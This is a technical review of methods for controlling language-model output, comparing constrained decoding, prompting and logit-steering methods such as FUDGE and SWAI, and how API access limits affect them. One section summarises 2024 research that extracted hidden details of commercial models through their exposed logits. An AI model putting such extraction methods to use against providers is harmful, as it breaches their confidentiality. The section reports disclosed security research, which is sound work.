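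Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave six open-weight models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and requested the answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points compared with free text. Adding the mask to the same prompt lowered it by another 1.6 points. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant loss, only three had that loss only when the mask was on.

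The mask's small effect makes sense because models usually write their reasoning inside a text field, where a JSON grammar allows almost anything. The request for formatted output itself changes how the model reasons. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of the formatted replies were shorter than the free-text ones, and that correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length had changed most. The pattern held with and without the mask.

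Three commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average when asked for a format. But enforcing an XML grammar with a mask lowered GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics by 59 points, the clearest example of a mask doing harm. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." instead of solving the problems. This did not happen with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training in structured output covered only JSON.

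Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking cannot reduce the chance of a correct answer under certain conditions. If Zₜ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t, then the probability of producing the correct answer y is

p_masked(y) = p(y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

No Z can exceed 1, so the result is at least p(y). The proof assumes that the correct answer satisfies the rule, that the reasoning before it stays the same, and that an answer in the wrong format counts as wrong, even if a person could understand it.

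This is consistent with the distortion that Park and colleagues found. In the example with 17 valid strings, 11111 has a probability of 1/32 with or without the mask, but exact conditioning would raise it to 1/17. A mask can therefore improve on unconstrained output and still fall short of what the model could achieve under the same rule.

Nguyen and colleagues tested open-weight models, keeping the prompt and the required format the same, and found that masking matched or improved accuracy. The most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, came from rules that use knowledge about the answer, such as requiring exactly four letters when the question contains four names. Forcing a model to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped too, but it lowered one model's accuracy on competition mathematics by 6.6%. The proof does not cover such cases, because the rule changes the model's reasoning.

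Correctly formatted output can still have wrong content, particularly when it comes from a small model. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that following a rigid schema can use up much of the capacity of a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters and lead to a wrong answer in a valid record. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) scored five small models separately for format and content on 14 tasks. Masking removed the format errors but left a gap in content accuracy that depended on model size. Small models can still benefit more than large ones if the constraint closely matches correct output. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), such a constraint helped Gemma-2-2B more than Qwen-2.5-32B.

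The most reliable remedy is to let the model reason before it has to follow a format. Lee and colleagues had models answer in free text and then convert the answer to the required format in a second step. This raised accuracy by an average of 6.8 points over doing both at once but roughly doubled the number of tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) combines the two steps in a single reply. The model reasons without a mask until it produces a trigger token, and the engine then enforces the format for the final answer. In the team's later tests, this added fewer than 15 tokens per reply.

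## Prompting compared with logit steering (2020–2026)

A model that reasons first and formats its answer afterwards is following an instruction. GPT-2, which PPLM and FUDGE steered, could not follow instructions reliably. It had learned only to continue text, so it might respond to "Write formally" with more advice about writing. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could pick up some tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and later models follow plain requests. Someone who wants formal text can now usually ask for it instead of steering the logits.

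### What instruction tuning changed

Instruction tuning further trains a language model on requests paired with good replies, and training on human preferences often follows. PPLM and FUDGE had to build p(x|a) from a base model and a separate attribute model. An instruction-tuned model represents p(x|a) directly, as CTRL did, but any sentence can serve as the control code. The user needs no labelled data, and text-only access is enough.

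The request also stays in the prefix, so it affects every next-token distribution from the first word. If the model has learned which openings suit a formal letter, it makes a prediction like FUDGE's without a separate predictor, but the user can't inspect that prediction or increase its strength.

Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, measured the effect on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT. They tested four decoding methods, including FUDGE, DExperts and NeuroLogic A*esque. NeuroLogic A*esque works like FUDGE, but instead of using a trained predictor, it generates the most likely continuation after each candidate token and checks whether the result has the attribute.

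The table shows how strongly texts from the instruction-tuned Mistral had each attribute. Three crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 10. The model wrote one text for each of 50 openings (20 for world news), and the prompt was a plain request with no examples.

| Attribute | Human writer | Prompt | FUDGE | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | 7.92 | 7.86 | 7.35 | 7.48 |
| Positive | 8.04 | 8.11 | 7.49 | 7.53 |
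| About world news | 7.84 | 7.89 | 7.14 | 7.21 |
| Sensationalist | 7.24 | 7.20 | 7.18 | 6.93 |
| Exciting | 7.44 | 7.53 | 6.97 | 7.03 |

Prompting performed best on every attribute, though its lead over FUDGE on sensationalism was negligible. The differences look small because unsteered text already scored well. It got 6.79 for world news, so FUDGE improved that score by about a third as much as prompting did.

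Instruction tuning made prompting a stronger alternative to FUDGE but barely changed how well FUDGE itself worked. On Mistral, FUDGE scored 7.38 for non-toxicity without instruction tuning and 7.35 with it.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Ashok was the only human writer. Some prompted replies also avoided the task. Given an obscene opening to continue, the model apologised and offered to help with something else, which is not toxic but doesn't continue the text. More importantly, the study treated prompting and steering as alternatives and did not test a request and a predictor together.

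### Counting words and sentences

Ashok and Póczos also set 13 structural requirements and used a program to check whether the text met them. These are some of the results for openings from RealToxicityPrompts. For reranking, they did not ask the model to meet the requirements.

| Requirement | Reranking | Prompt | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 words | 2% | 78% | 8% |
| Exactly 5 words | 2% | 12% | 3% |
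| Exactly 10 words | 0% | 14% | 9% |
| Exactly 1 sentence | 6% | 88% | 50% |
| Exactly 2 sentences | 62% | 92% | 100% |
| Exactly 3 sentences | 78% | 88% | 96% |

NeuroLogic beat prompting where the model's ordinary output often met the requirement. It did badly where suitable texts were rare, because steering has to work with the probabilities the model already gives. Stating the requirement in the prompt changes those probabilities. Without such a prompt, for example, the model almost never stopped within ten words.

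No method produced a text with exactly two verbs on any of the five sets of openings. Ordinary sentences often contain two verbs, so a fault in the automatic counter is a more likely explanation than an inability to write such texts.

Ashok and Póczos note that Sun and colleagues had also found style easier than structure and numerical planning in 2023. Both results describe old models, but GPT-5.6 Luna still missed more than a third of the keyword patterns that Sun and Meel gave it in a prompt. Although few everyday requests look like those patterns, the result shows that a capable prompted model can miss a rule that a program can enforce.

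### Twelve systems under the same conditions

In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) concluded that specialised systems consistently outperform prompted general-purpose models, contrary to Ashok and Póczos. They ran 12 systems on the same four sets of openings, with the settings from the original papers, and averaged the results of three classifiers for each attribute.

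| System | Right sentiment | Right topic | Both at once | Seconds per text (sentiment) | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 91.2% | 84.0% | not tested | 2.84 | 9.4 GB |
| PPLM | 73.8% | 72.1% | 51.9% | 37.42 | 1.5 GB |
| DExperts | 50.4% | not tested | not tested | 0.19 | 9.2 GB |
| Llama 2 70B, prompted | 90.7% | 55.6% | 48.4% | 1.91 | 137.9 GB |
| Falcon 40B, prompted | 79.8% | 45.9% | 29.3% | 1.37 | 83.6 GB |

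GeDi and the prompted Llama 2 were nearly tied on sentiment. GeDi had a large lead on topics, but all three topic classifiers were trained on AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories. GeDi uses the same four categories, while Llama 2 was not given the classifiers' criteria for "world" news.

PPLM's topic score seems to come from an easier task. Its word lists had no equivalent for sports, business or world news, so the score covers only science and technology, the category on which every system did best.

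The DExperts result probably comes from a set-up error. With two possible sentiments, its 50.4% is about what a system would score by ignoring the request. Liu and colleagues had reported 95.4% on one of the same sets of openings, where the new test found 50.5%. A fine-tuned system called Multi CTG also scored at chance, with 12.5% for eight combinations of sentiment and topic. Running every system's code as a black box treats the systems alike, but it can hide a missing setting.

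The study therefore supports the narrower claim that a steered GPT-2 could match a prompted model many times its size on sentiment. Both prompted models date from 2023, so the results don't show how GeDi would compare with a current one.

It also gives a reason to distrust perplexity in such comparisons. On the sentiment task, the prompted Falcon's texts had an average perplexity of 1,911, against 30 for PPLM. Lorandi and Belz also used SLOR, which subtracts the log-probability a text would have from the frequency of its words alone and divides by its length:

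SLOR(x) = [log p(x) − log p_words(x)] / n

SLOR doesn't penalise a text for using rare words. By this measure, Falcon and PPLM were nearly equal, at 12.7 and 12.9.

### SWAI: steering with a table of word statistics

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent result in favour of logit steering. Its method, SWAI, is simpler than FUDGE. It goes back to weighted decoding, but scores every token instead of a short list of words. It uses no predictor and trains no model.

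It starts with texts labelled by attribute, such as news articles at three reading levels. For each token v and level r, the program compares how often v appears at that level with how often it appears at the others:

s(v) = log [c / (N − c)] − log [c′ / (N′ − c′)]

Here c is the token's count at the chosen level and N is the total number of tokens there. The symbols c′ and N′ are the same figures for the other levels combined. SWAI first adds a small amount to every count to avoid dividing by zero. It then divides s by its estimated standard error:

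z(v) = s(v) / √(1/c + 1/c′)

If "people" appears 900 times in 100,000 tokens of elementary text and 600 times in 200,000 tokens of other text, it is three times as common in elementary text and has a z-score of about 21. A rare word with counts of 3 and 2 has the same ratio but a z-score of only 1.2, because a difference based on so few examples could be due to chance.

During generation, the program takes the model's 100 most likely tokens, finds the 50 with the highest z-scores and adds 1.5 to their logits. This multiplies their odds against the other 50 by about 4.5. If the favoured tokens start with half the probability, they end up with 82%. The bonus is much smaller than the one in Yang and Klein's weighted decoding baseline, and it goes only to tokens that were already plausible.

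The table can also affect sentence structure. The full stop has the second-highest score in the elementary table, after "people", and the comma is among the top five in the advanced table. Making full stops more likely shortens sentences, which PPLM's list of 1,000 common words could not do.

An and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite articles at a given reading level and requests at a given level of politeness. GPT-4o then classified each text into one of three levels.

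| Method | Right reading level | Perplexity (reading) | Right politeness | Perplexity (politeness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 37.1% | 12.0 | 56.7% | 18.6 |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 11.9 | 22.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 13.1 | 68.8% | 15.6 |
| SWAI | 84.5% | 8.9 | 77.2% | 25.9 |

SWAI's score of 84.5% is impressive for a lookup table. Prompting scored 37.1%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, because An and colleagues used Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning, so the model had not learned to follow instructions. Their result shows that SWAI can steer such a model, but it provides very little evidence about whether SWAI would beat a prompt on the chat version of Llama 3.1.

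The word statistics themselves clearly matter, since shuffling the scores among tokens lowered accuracy on reading level by 28 to 46 points. When the program used the advanced table to write elementary text, accuracy for that level fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. Length limits don't explain this drop. They might have given the judge a clue, since elementary texts could have at most 650 tokens and advanced ones 1,000, but they stayed the same in this test.

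Gemini 3.5 Flash also judged SWAI's texts, in addition to GPT-4o, and put 85.2% of them at the intended reading level. Three human annotators did so for 71% on average, though the percentages suggest that they read only 17 texts per level. Neither Gemini nor the annotators judged the prompted texts.

None of the scores measures whether a rewritten article keeps its meaning. One elementary text on the Amazon is easy to read but implies that the Amazon is in Africa, with the sentence "There are other rainforests in other parts of Africa."

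The bonus also needs tuning. Lowering it from 1.5 to 1.0 cut accuracy on reading level from 84.5% to 64.7%, and raising it to 2.0 or more also reduced accuracy. On politeness, SWAI's perplexity was 40% higher than prompting's, which suggests less natural wording, although perplexity is an imperfect guide. SWAI's eight-point lead over DExperts on politeness is uncertain. The DExperts percentages are multiples of 1/77, which suggests a sample of only 77 texts, so eight points amount to about six texts.

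SWAI scores higher than DExperts on toxicity when F1 is calculated in the same way for both, by 0.55 to 0.31 on toxic texts or by 0.70 to 0.58 averaged across the toxic and harmless classes. F1 combines precision, the share of texts judged toxic that were meant to be, with recall, the share of intended toxic texts that were judged toxic. The reported scores, 0.552 for SWAI and 0.585 for DExperts, are in the opposite order because they use different definitions. SWAI's F1 covers toxic texts alone, and its results are consistent with a test of 300 texts in which 40 of the 104 intended to be toxic were judged so. The DExperts F1 averages the two classes, and its results are consistent with 78 texts and 4 successes out of 20. Both methods failed to write toxic text most of the time when that was the target.

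### Adding steering to a prompt

A user of an instruction-tuned model can combine a prompt with a predictor, so the more useful comparison is between a good prompt alone and the same prompt with steering.

Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SyRuP*, tested this with system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot before the user's first message. Their method scores each candidate token as follows:

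score(v) = ℓ(v) + λᵣ · r(v) + λ꜀ · [ℓ(v) − ℓ₀(v)]

The first term, ℓ, is the token's logit with the system prompt in place. The second is a learned reward for following that prompt. The third exaggerates whatever effect the prompt already had by adding λ꜀ times the difference between ℓ and ℓ₀, the token's logit under a neutral prompt. If a request for formality raises the logit of "prefer" from 1.0 to 1.8, the difference is 0.8, and a λ꜀ of 1 would raise the logit again, to 2.6.

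All versions of the models received the system prompt. GPT-4o mini rated how well the replies followed it, from 1 to 5. SyRuP raised the average from 3.25 to 3.95 for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, from 3.81 to 4.23 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 3.91 to 4.32 for Llama 3.1 8B. It came first in all 15 combinations of model and task.

The reward model was trained on data from the same family as this benchmark. On IFEval, where a program checks whether the output follows explicit instructions, SyRuP only matched the strongest alternatives. SyRuP also needs white-box access, because its reward model takes the language model's activations as input.

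*PromptCD* (2026) contrasts a model's predictions under a positive and a negative prompt, which requires only logit access. The method resembles DExperts but uses one model with two prompts in place of two fine-tuned models, so adding an attribute requires writing a sentence or two instead of using a training set. However, if the model's predictions reflect a wrong reading of an instruction, the contrast will amplify the error.

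Jin and colleagues' Japanese chatbot provides the clearest evidence from human users. Using an instruction-tuned model, they compared FUDGE with a simple prompt, which was a weak baseline, and a detailed one that described the level, included a sample dialogue and listed 100 expressions the student knew. Students understood 83.3% of replies with FUDGE and 58.3% with the detailed prompt, a difference of nine replies out of 36. Generating five replies and keeping the one with the easiest vocabulary also achieved 58.3%.

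Two smaller results also favour steering. In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025), FUDGE and two methods based on learned values all improved the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on general requests. *ECO Decoding* (2025) found that DialoGPT steered with FUDGE was better at expressing a given emotion than Llama 2 prompted without examples, even though DialoGPT had only 176 million parameters.

*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested methods that had made earlier models more truthful. Without them, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave answers that were both truthful and informative to 59 of 100 questions. Lowering the temperature to 0.3 raised this to 61, and no token-level method did better. One token-level method raised the number of truthful answers from 66 to 93, but fewer answers were informative, and the number that were both fell to 57.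 With only 100 questions, differences of two answers could be chance. Still, the study suggests that gains on older models may not carry over to models that instruction tuning has already improved.

### Strength, combinations and contrary text

Logit steering lets the user set its strength with a number instead of words such as "slightly" and "very" in a prompt. The number gives finer control, but does not guarantee that the output will change evenly as it increases. In Jin and colleagues' simulated conversations, raising the predictor's weight from 25% to 50% left the share of words above the student's level at about 14%, while raising it to 90% lowered the share to 11.9%. Prompts are even less predictable. *SENSESHIFT* (2026), which controls sentiment on a continuous scale, notes that slight changes in a prompt can alter the result, and its prompts for existing models were revised repeatedly.

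Prompting handled combined attributes better in Lorandi and Belz's test. Requesting a topic as well as a sentiment lowered Llama 2's success rate for sentiment only from 89.1% to 87.6%, but lowered PPLM's from 73.2% to 59.7%. A text counted as correct if most classifiers agreed. Llama 2 met both requests less than half the time, mainly because it was already weak on topics. Steering with predictors requires building and weighting one for each attribute, whereas a prompt can just mention another attribute.

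Real prompts often nest constraints, such as asking for a report in which only the summary uses bullet points and each bullet is one sentence. *IFHierBench* (2026) points out that methods such as PPLM and FUDGE apply a constraint to the whole response, and that nobody yet knows whether they can handle nested constraints. A predictor could in principle learn them, but it would need suitable training data.

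Steering has an advantage when other text conflicts with the instruction. A prompt is part of the text the model reads, so later text can dilute or contradict it. Jin and colleagues found that prompted chatbots drifted back towards near-native Japanese over six turns, while FUDGE's vocabulary stayed at about the same level. FUDGE applies its scores again at every token, and a user's message can't turn it off.

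A strong enough context can still outweigh the steering. This usually happened with DExperts on openings that GPT-2 almost always continued negatively. Jin and colleagues' results also do not cover deliberate attacks, since their students were trying to learn Japanese and had no reason to work against the chatbot.

### Cost, planning and revision

Prompting usually adds a few tokens to the input. The extra computation needed for steering depends on the attribute model. SWAI only looks up scores in a table, but FUDGE took 14 hours to write five ironic two-sentence stories in Ashok and Póczos's tests, and NeuroLogic had not finished one after 24 hours. Yang and Klein's FUDGE had written all of its topic texts in 15 minutes. Much of the difference probably comes from Ashok and Póczos's classifier, RoBERTa-large, which reads text in both directions and so cannot reuse its computations for earlier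 tokens.

Steering also requires work before generation starts. To build their predictors, Ashok and Póczos generated three continuations for each of up to 10,000 openings and had GPT-3.5 label them. This work is worthwhile when a company needs an attribute in millions of replies, but not when someone needs it in a single letter.

Prompted models also have an advantage with sentence-level structure because a user can ask for an outline or a list of rhymes before the poem. This planning can help in the same way as the hidden text that Lin and colleagues analysed. FUDGE has to predict in a single step whether an opening can lead to a rhyme, whereas a model that has already listed its rhymes only has to write lines that reach them.

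A prompted model that receives its own draft can also revise it, including the first word, which PPLM and FUDGE cannot do. Having a draft may make the task easier. In tests for *SENSESHIFT*, models first had to fill a gap in a text with a sentence of a given sentiment, and they did poorly. They did better when they received the full text and had to replace the existing sentence.

Prompting also makes rejection sampling practical when a program can check the result. In Ashok and Póczos's test, the model wrote exactly ten words 14% of the time when asked to. Without the request, even the best of several drafts never had ten words. If every opening were equally difficult, a program that counted the words and retried would need about seven attempts on average with the request.

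*From Instruction to Output* (2026) concludes that prompting offers broader control than decoding methods, which it describes as inflexible for tone and discourse structure. But its examples of decoding methods are constrained beam search and changes to nucleus sampling, neither of which predicts how a text will turn out. FUDGE does make such predictions, and its results on metre, rhyme and difficulty show that the criticism does not apply to all decoding methods. Prompting is the more plausible choice for controlling the order of an argument, because a planned outline sets that order directly and no study covered here trained a predictor for it.

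A program can also let a model plan first and then steer its final draft. A fair test would give a current instruction-tuned model the same carefully written prompt with and without a predictor, let it plan and revise in both cases, and have people judge the attribute, the meaning and the quality of the writing. None of these studies does all of that. Jin and colleagues came closest, but their study had only six students and one attribute.

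## Access to logits and internals (2020–2026)

Researchers can run that test on any model whose weights they can download. They mostly can't run it on the leading commercial models, because a predictor has to read and change next-token scores that the companies no longer provide. In 2021, OpenAI's API still returned enough of GPT-3's scores for Liu and colleagues to steer it with DExperts.

### What each method needs

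The table lists kinds of access from most to least. Someone with one kind of access can also use the methods in the rows below it.

| Access | What the user can do | Methods it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, activations and gradients | Read and change the model's internal state | PPLM, MuCoLa, KV cache steering, SyRuP |
| Full logits at every step | Change the score of any token before sampling | GeDi, constrained decoding, NFA-LM |
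| Top log-probabilities at every step | Read the scores of the likeliest tokens and choose one | FUDGE, DExperts, RAD, SWAI |
| A fixed token bias | Add the same numbers to the logits throughout a reply | Weighted decoding with a word list |
| Text only | Send a prompt and read the reply | Prompting, rejection sampling, best-of-K |

A log-probability is the logarithm of a token's probability. At a temperature of 1, it equals the token's logit minus a number that is the same for every token:

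log pᵢ = uᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

FUDGE gives the same result whether it adds the predictor's score to logits or to log-probabilities. At each step, logits and log-probabilities differ by a number that is the same for every token, and this number cancels when the program rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

FUDGE uses only next-token scores, so it doesn't need white-box access, although people often group it with PPLM as a method that does. The scores of the 200 likeliest tokens are enough, though a much shorter list would weaken FUDGE. Constrained decoding depends more on a long list, because a short one may contain none of the tokens the grammar allows.

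Companies that keep a model's weights secret usually withhold its logits too, so users of a closed service may be unable to run either PPLM or FUDGE.

Besides reading the scores, FUDGE needs the model to continue from each token the program chooses. This is automatic when the model runs on the user's own computer, but on a commercial service it depends on prefilling, which lets the user supply the beginning of the model's reply.

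### Why a fixed bias cannot run FUDGE

Some services let users change logits without seeing them. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* describes a setting called `logit_bias`. The user sends a list of tokens, each with a number from −100 to 100, and the service adds these numbers to the tokens' logits before sampling. A bias of 1 multiplies a token's odds by about 2.7, and a bias of 100 by about 10⁴³, which in effect forces the model to choose that token.

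This is the same operation FUDGE performs, but each request carries only one list of biases, which applies to the whole reply. In the "Do you" example, the logarithms of the predictor's estimates are −1.61 for "want" (an estimate of 0.2), −1.20 for "need" (0.3) and −0.11 for "prefer" (0.9). If a user sent these logarithms as biases, the next token would follow FUDGE's distribution exactly.

The biases cause errors at later tokens. Suppose the reply continues to "Please let us know what you". Here "want" does little harm, so the predictor would give it 0.85, against 0.9 for "prefer", and FUDGE would treat the two words almost equally. But the request still applies the old biases, so the odds of "want" against "prefer" are about a quarter of what they should be.

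Rhyme poses the same problem. In FUDGE's couplet about fear, "clear" had to come only at the tenth syllable of the line, but a fixed bias would have favoured the word from the start.

A fixed bias can ban a word or encourage a list of words. It works the same way as weighted decoding and has the same weaknesses. SWAI also uses a fixed table of scores, but at each step it checks which tokens are already plausible before adding a bonus, which `logit_bias` can't do.

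### One request per token

A user could get around this by requesting one token at a time. Their program would send the prompt and the reply so far, request the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens, run the predictor on each one, and choose a token itself. It would then add that token to the reply and send everything again.

For a prompt of m tokens and a reply of n tokens, the program sends

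nm + n(n − 1)/2

input tokens in total. With a 200-token prompt and a 500-token reply, the prompt accounts for 100,000 of these and the growing reply for another 124,750.

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists GPT-6 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, an ordinary reply of this length costs $0.0054. Generating it one token per request costs $0.4545, about 84 times as much, not counting the cost of running the predictor. Input cached from an earlier request costs only $0.20 per million tokens. Even if all the input qualified for that price, the steered reply would cost about nine times as much as an ordinary one.

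The cost is still small for a single letter. Delay may matter more, because each request has to wait for the one before it. At half a second per request, a 500-token reply would take more than four minutes. The cost also rises faster than the length of the reply. For 1,000 tokens, the program would send 699,500 input tokens, about three times as many as for 500.

The calculation assumes that the service returns enough log-probabilities and continues a partial reply exactly where it stopped. OpenAI's chat interface represents a conversation as a list of messages, so a program would have to send its unfinished reply as one of those messages and ask for the rest. The model might then give different probabilities than it would in the middle of an uninterrupted reply.

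### What exposed scores revealed in 2024

People can also use logits to learn about the model that produced them. A language model's last layer turns a list of activations, often a few thousand numbers, into a logit for every token in the vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries or more. The logits therefore follow a pattern that depends on the layer and on the number of activations.

Two teams used this in 2024 to learn unpublished details of OpenAI's models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in fees. This confirmed that the final list of activations had 1,024 numbers in Ada and 2,048 in Babbage. They estimated that doing the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a widely used chat model, would cost less than $2,000.

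In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta estimated, for less than $1,000, that GPT-3.5 Turbo's embedding vector has a length of about 4,096. They also showed that the pattern in a model's logits can identify which model produced an output and reveal some kinds of update.

Neither team obtained a working copy of a model. In a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a list of 4,096 activations, the last layer has about 410 million weights, but the layers that do most of the processing stay hidden. The findings still mattered commercially, because companies had kept the sizes of their models secret and discovering them cost very little.

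Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services. OpenAI limited how users could combine token biases with reported log-probabilities. This limit alone would not have stopped a program from running FUDGE one request at a time, since such a program reads log-probabilities without setting biases, but broader restrictions came later.

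### Restrictions on commercial models in 2026

OpenAI made log-probabilities unavailable on most of its reasoning models, which write hidden working before their visible reply. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed*, users reported that models in the GPT-5 series returned the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". GPT-5.1 still returned some log-probabilities.

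In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature, top-p (the nucleus sampling setting) and requests for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna offer that option, so their users can keep all three by turning reasoning off, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer it.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026. The release note covers changes to reasoning and instructions but doesn't mention sampling settings or log-probabilities, so it's unclear from the note whether the GPT-6 rule still applies.

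It is also unclear whether newer OpenAI models support `logit_bias`. OpenAI's general reference still includes it but warns that newer reasoning models may not support every setting. The GPT-6 guide doesn't list it among the settings to remove, but that is only weak evidence that GPT-6 accepts it. A developer would have to test it on the specific model.

OpenAI is retiring the older models without built-in reasoning that it designed these controls for. It plans to shut down GPT-3.5 Turbo and the original GPT-4 on October 23, 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027.

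Anthropic's service returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or a later model, including Claude Opus 5, sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Anthropic recommends prompting to guide the model's behaviour. These models also reject prefilled replies, so a user couldn't build a reply one token at a time by sending back the partial text, even if the service supplied token scores.

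Google made similar changes with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Both ignore temperature, top-p and top-k and reject prefilled replies. Google announced that the changes would apply to all future Gemini models and later generations would return an error instead of ignoring the settings. Google's page for cloud customers, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, lists the same restrictions for that model, which was released on July 21, 2026. The service also returns an error if a user sets a penalty for repeated words.

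An API can mislead users more by ignoring a setting than by rejecting it. A developer who lowers the temperature on Gemini 3.6 Flash gets a normal reply, with no sign that the API ignored the setting.

The newer Gemini models have also stopped returning log-probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's forum, the developer J_Kvt asked whether this was a fault, since log-probabilities had worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash. J_Kvt was told that the service was working as intended and that 3.X models no longer return them. Gemini 2.5 Flash is no longer an alternative, because requests for it have gone to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite since December 1, 2026, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes Google's announcements.

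Sources conflict on whether Gemini 4 models accept a custom temperature. Google's July announcement implies that they should reject it, but Neon, a database company that resells access to several companies' models, lists temperature as a supported setting for Gemini 4 Argon. Google may have reversed its decision, or Neon's service may accept the setting without passing it on.

Of these losses, temperature matters least for steering because it never changes the order of the tokens. In the film example, lowering it to 0.5 raises "long" from 66.5% to 86.7% and cuts "superb" from 9.0% to 1.6%. No temperature would make "superb" the most likely word. The loss of log-probabilities and prefilled replies matters more because FUDGE needs both when it runs over the internet.

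None of these companies says on its pages that the 2024 findings led to the later restrictions, and the timing doesn't establish a link. OpenAI ties its rule to reasoning. Log-probabilities are harder to interpret when they depend on text hidden from the user, and they would also help a competitor train a model to imitate the original. Either reason could have led to the restrictions.

### Open-weight models and structured outputs

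Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use every method in the table. The main obstacle is hardware. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 GB of memory, and one with 70 billion needs about 140 GB, which is more than most graphics cards have.

Downloading a model's weights can give users more control than the company's hosted service allows. Moonshot AI has published the weights of Kimi K2.5, so users can run the model themselves and change its logits freely. Users of the hosted service can't change the temperature, top-p or the number of replies per request, according to Kimi's *models overview*.

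Closed services still offer one form of logit steering, called structured outputs, which the provider runs for the user. The user sends a JSON schema, and the service makes the reply follow it. OpenAI's strict mode is off by default and supports only part of the JSON Schema standard. Anthropic and Google both recommend structured outputs to developers who used to prefill a reply to control its format.

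The user never sees a logit, so this works with text-only access. But like any mask, it can enforce only rules that a program can check token by token.

### Choosing among finished replies

A user of a closed service can generate several replies and use a classifier to choose one with the desired attribute, such as formality or a particular topic. This form of rejection sampling takes 1/P(a) attempts on average, where P(a) is the share of replies with the attribute. Unsteered GPT-2 produces the desired topic 11% of the time, so a user would need about nine attempts on average, and 26 for a 95% chance of at least one success.

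This is usually far cheaper than steering over the internet. The table compares the costs for a 200-token prompt and a 500-token reply at GPT-6 Sol's prices, excluding the classifier or predictor. The third row is Mudgal and colleagues' blockwise method.

| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost | Compared with one reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reply | 200 | 500 | $0.0054 | 1× |
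| Nine complete replies | 1,800 | 4,500 | $0.0486 | 9× |
| Six candidates for each 32-token block | 42,240 | 3,000 | $0.1145 | 21× |
| One request per token | 224,750 | 500 | $0.4545 | 84× |

At these prices, rejection sampling is cheaper than sending one request per token if at least about 1 in 84 replies has the attribute. It can also be faster, because a program can request all the replies at once. OpenAI allows up to 128 replies to one chat request. If 1% of replies have the attribute, a batch of 128 has a 72% chance of containing at least one of them. Google has dropped its equivalent setting for Gemini 3 models, so users of those models have to send the same prompt repeatedly.

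The blockwise method falls between the two in compute, and unlike FUDGE it needs no scores. But the model must continue from the chosen block, so the method doesn't work on recent Claude and Gemini models either, because they don't allow prefilled replies.

Rejection sampling depends heavily on the classifier's accuracy when the attribute is rare. Suppose 11% of replies are on topic, and a classifier accepts 90% of those and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 replies, it accepts 99 that are on topic and 89 that aren't, so nearly half of the accepted replies are off topic.

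A good prompt helps with both problems. If asking for the topic in the prompt raises the share of on-topic replies to 50%, the user needs two attempts on average instead of nine, and 90% of the replies that the same classifier accepts are on topic. A user with text-only access should try this before relying on a classifier.

Users no longer have to supply their own classifier. In October 2026, OpenAI introduced a Decisions API, which uses GPT-6 Luna to return typed answers, such as a choice from a fixed list, and accepts up to 400 questions per request. Google followed in November with Gemini Decision 1, which Releasebot describes as giving calibrated decisions. If a model is calibrated, about 80% of the texts it gives an 80% chance of having an attribute do have it. Either service could classify finished replies without labelled data from the user, but neither gives access to the logits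 of the model that writes the replies.

### Steering by the provider

A company that hides its model's logits from users can still change them before sampling each token, for example with a predictor like FUDGE's or a pair of small models like those in DExperts. Users would see only the resulting text. A small auxiliary model would add very little to the computation of a large one.

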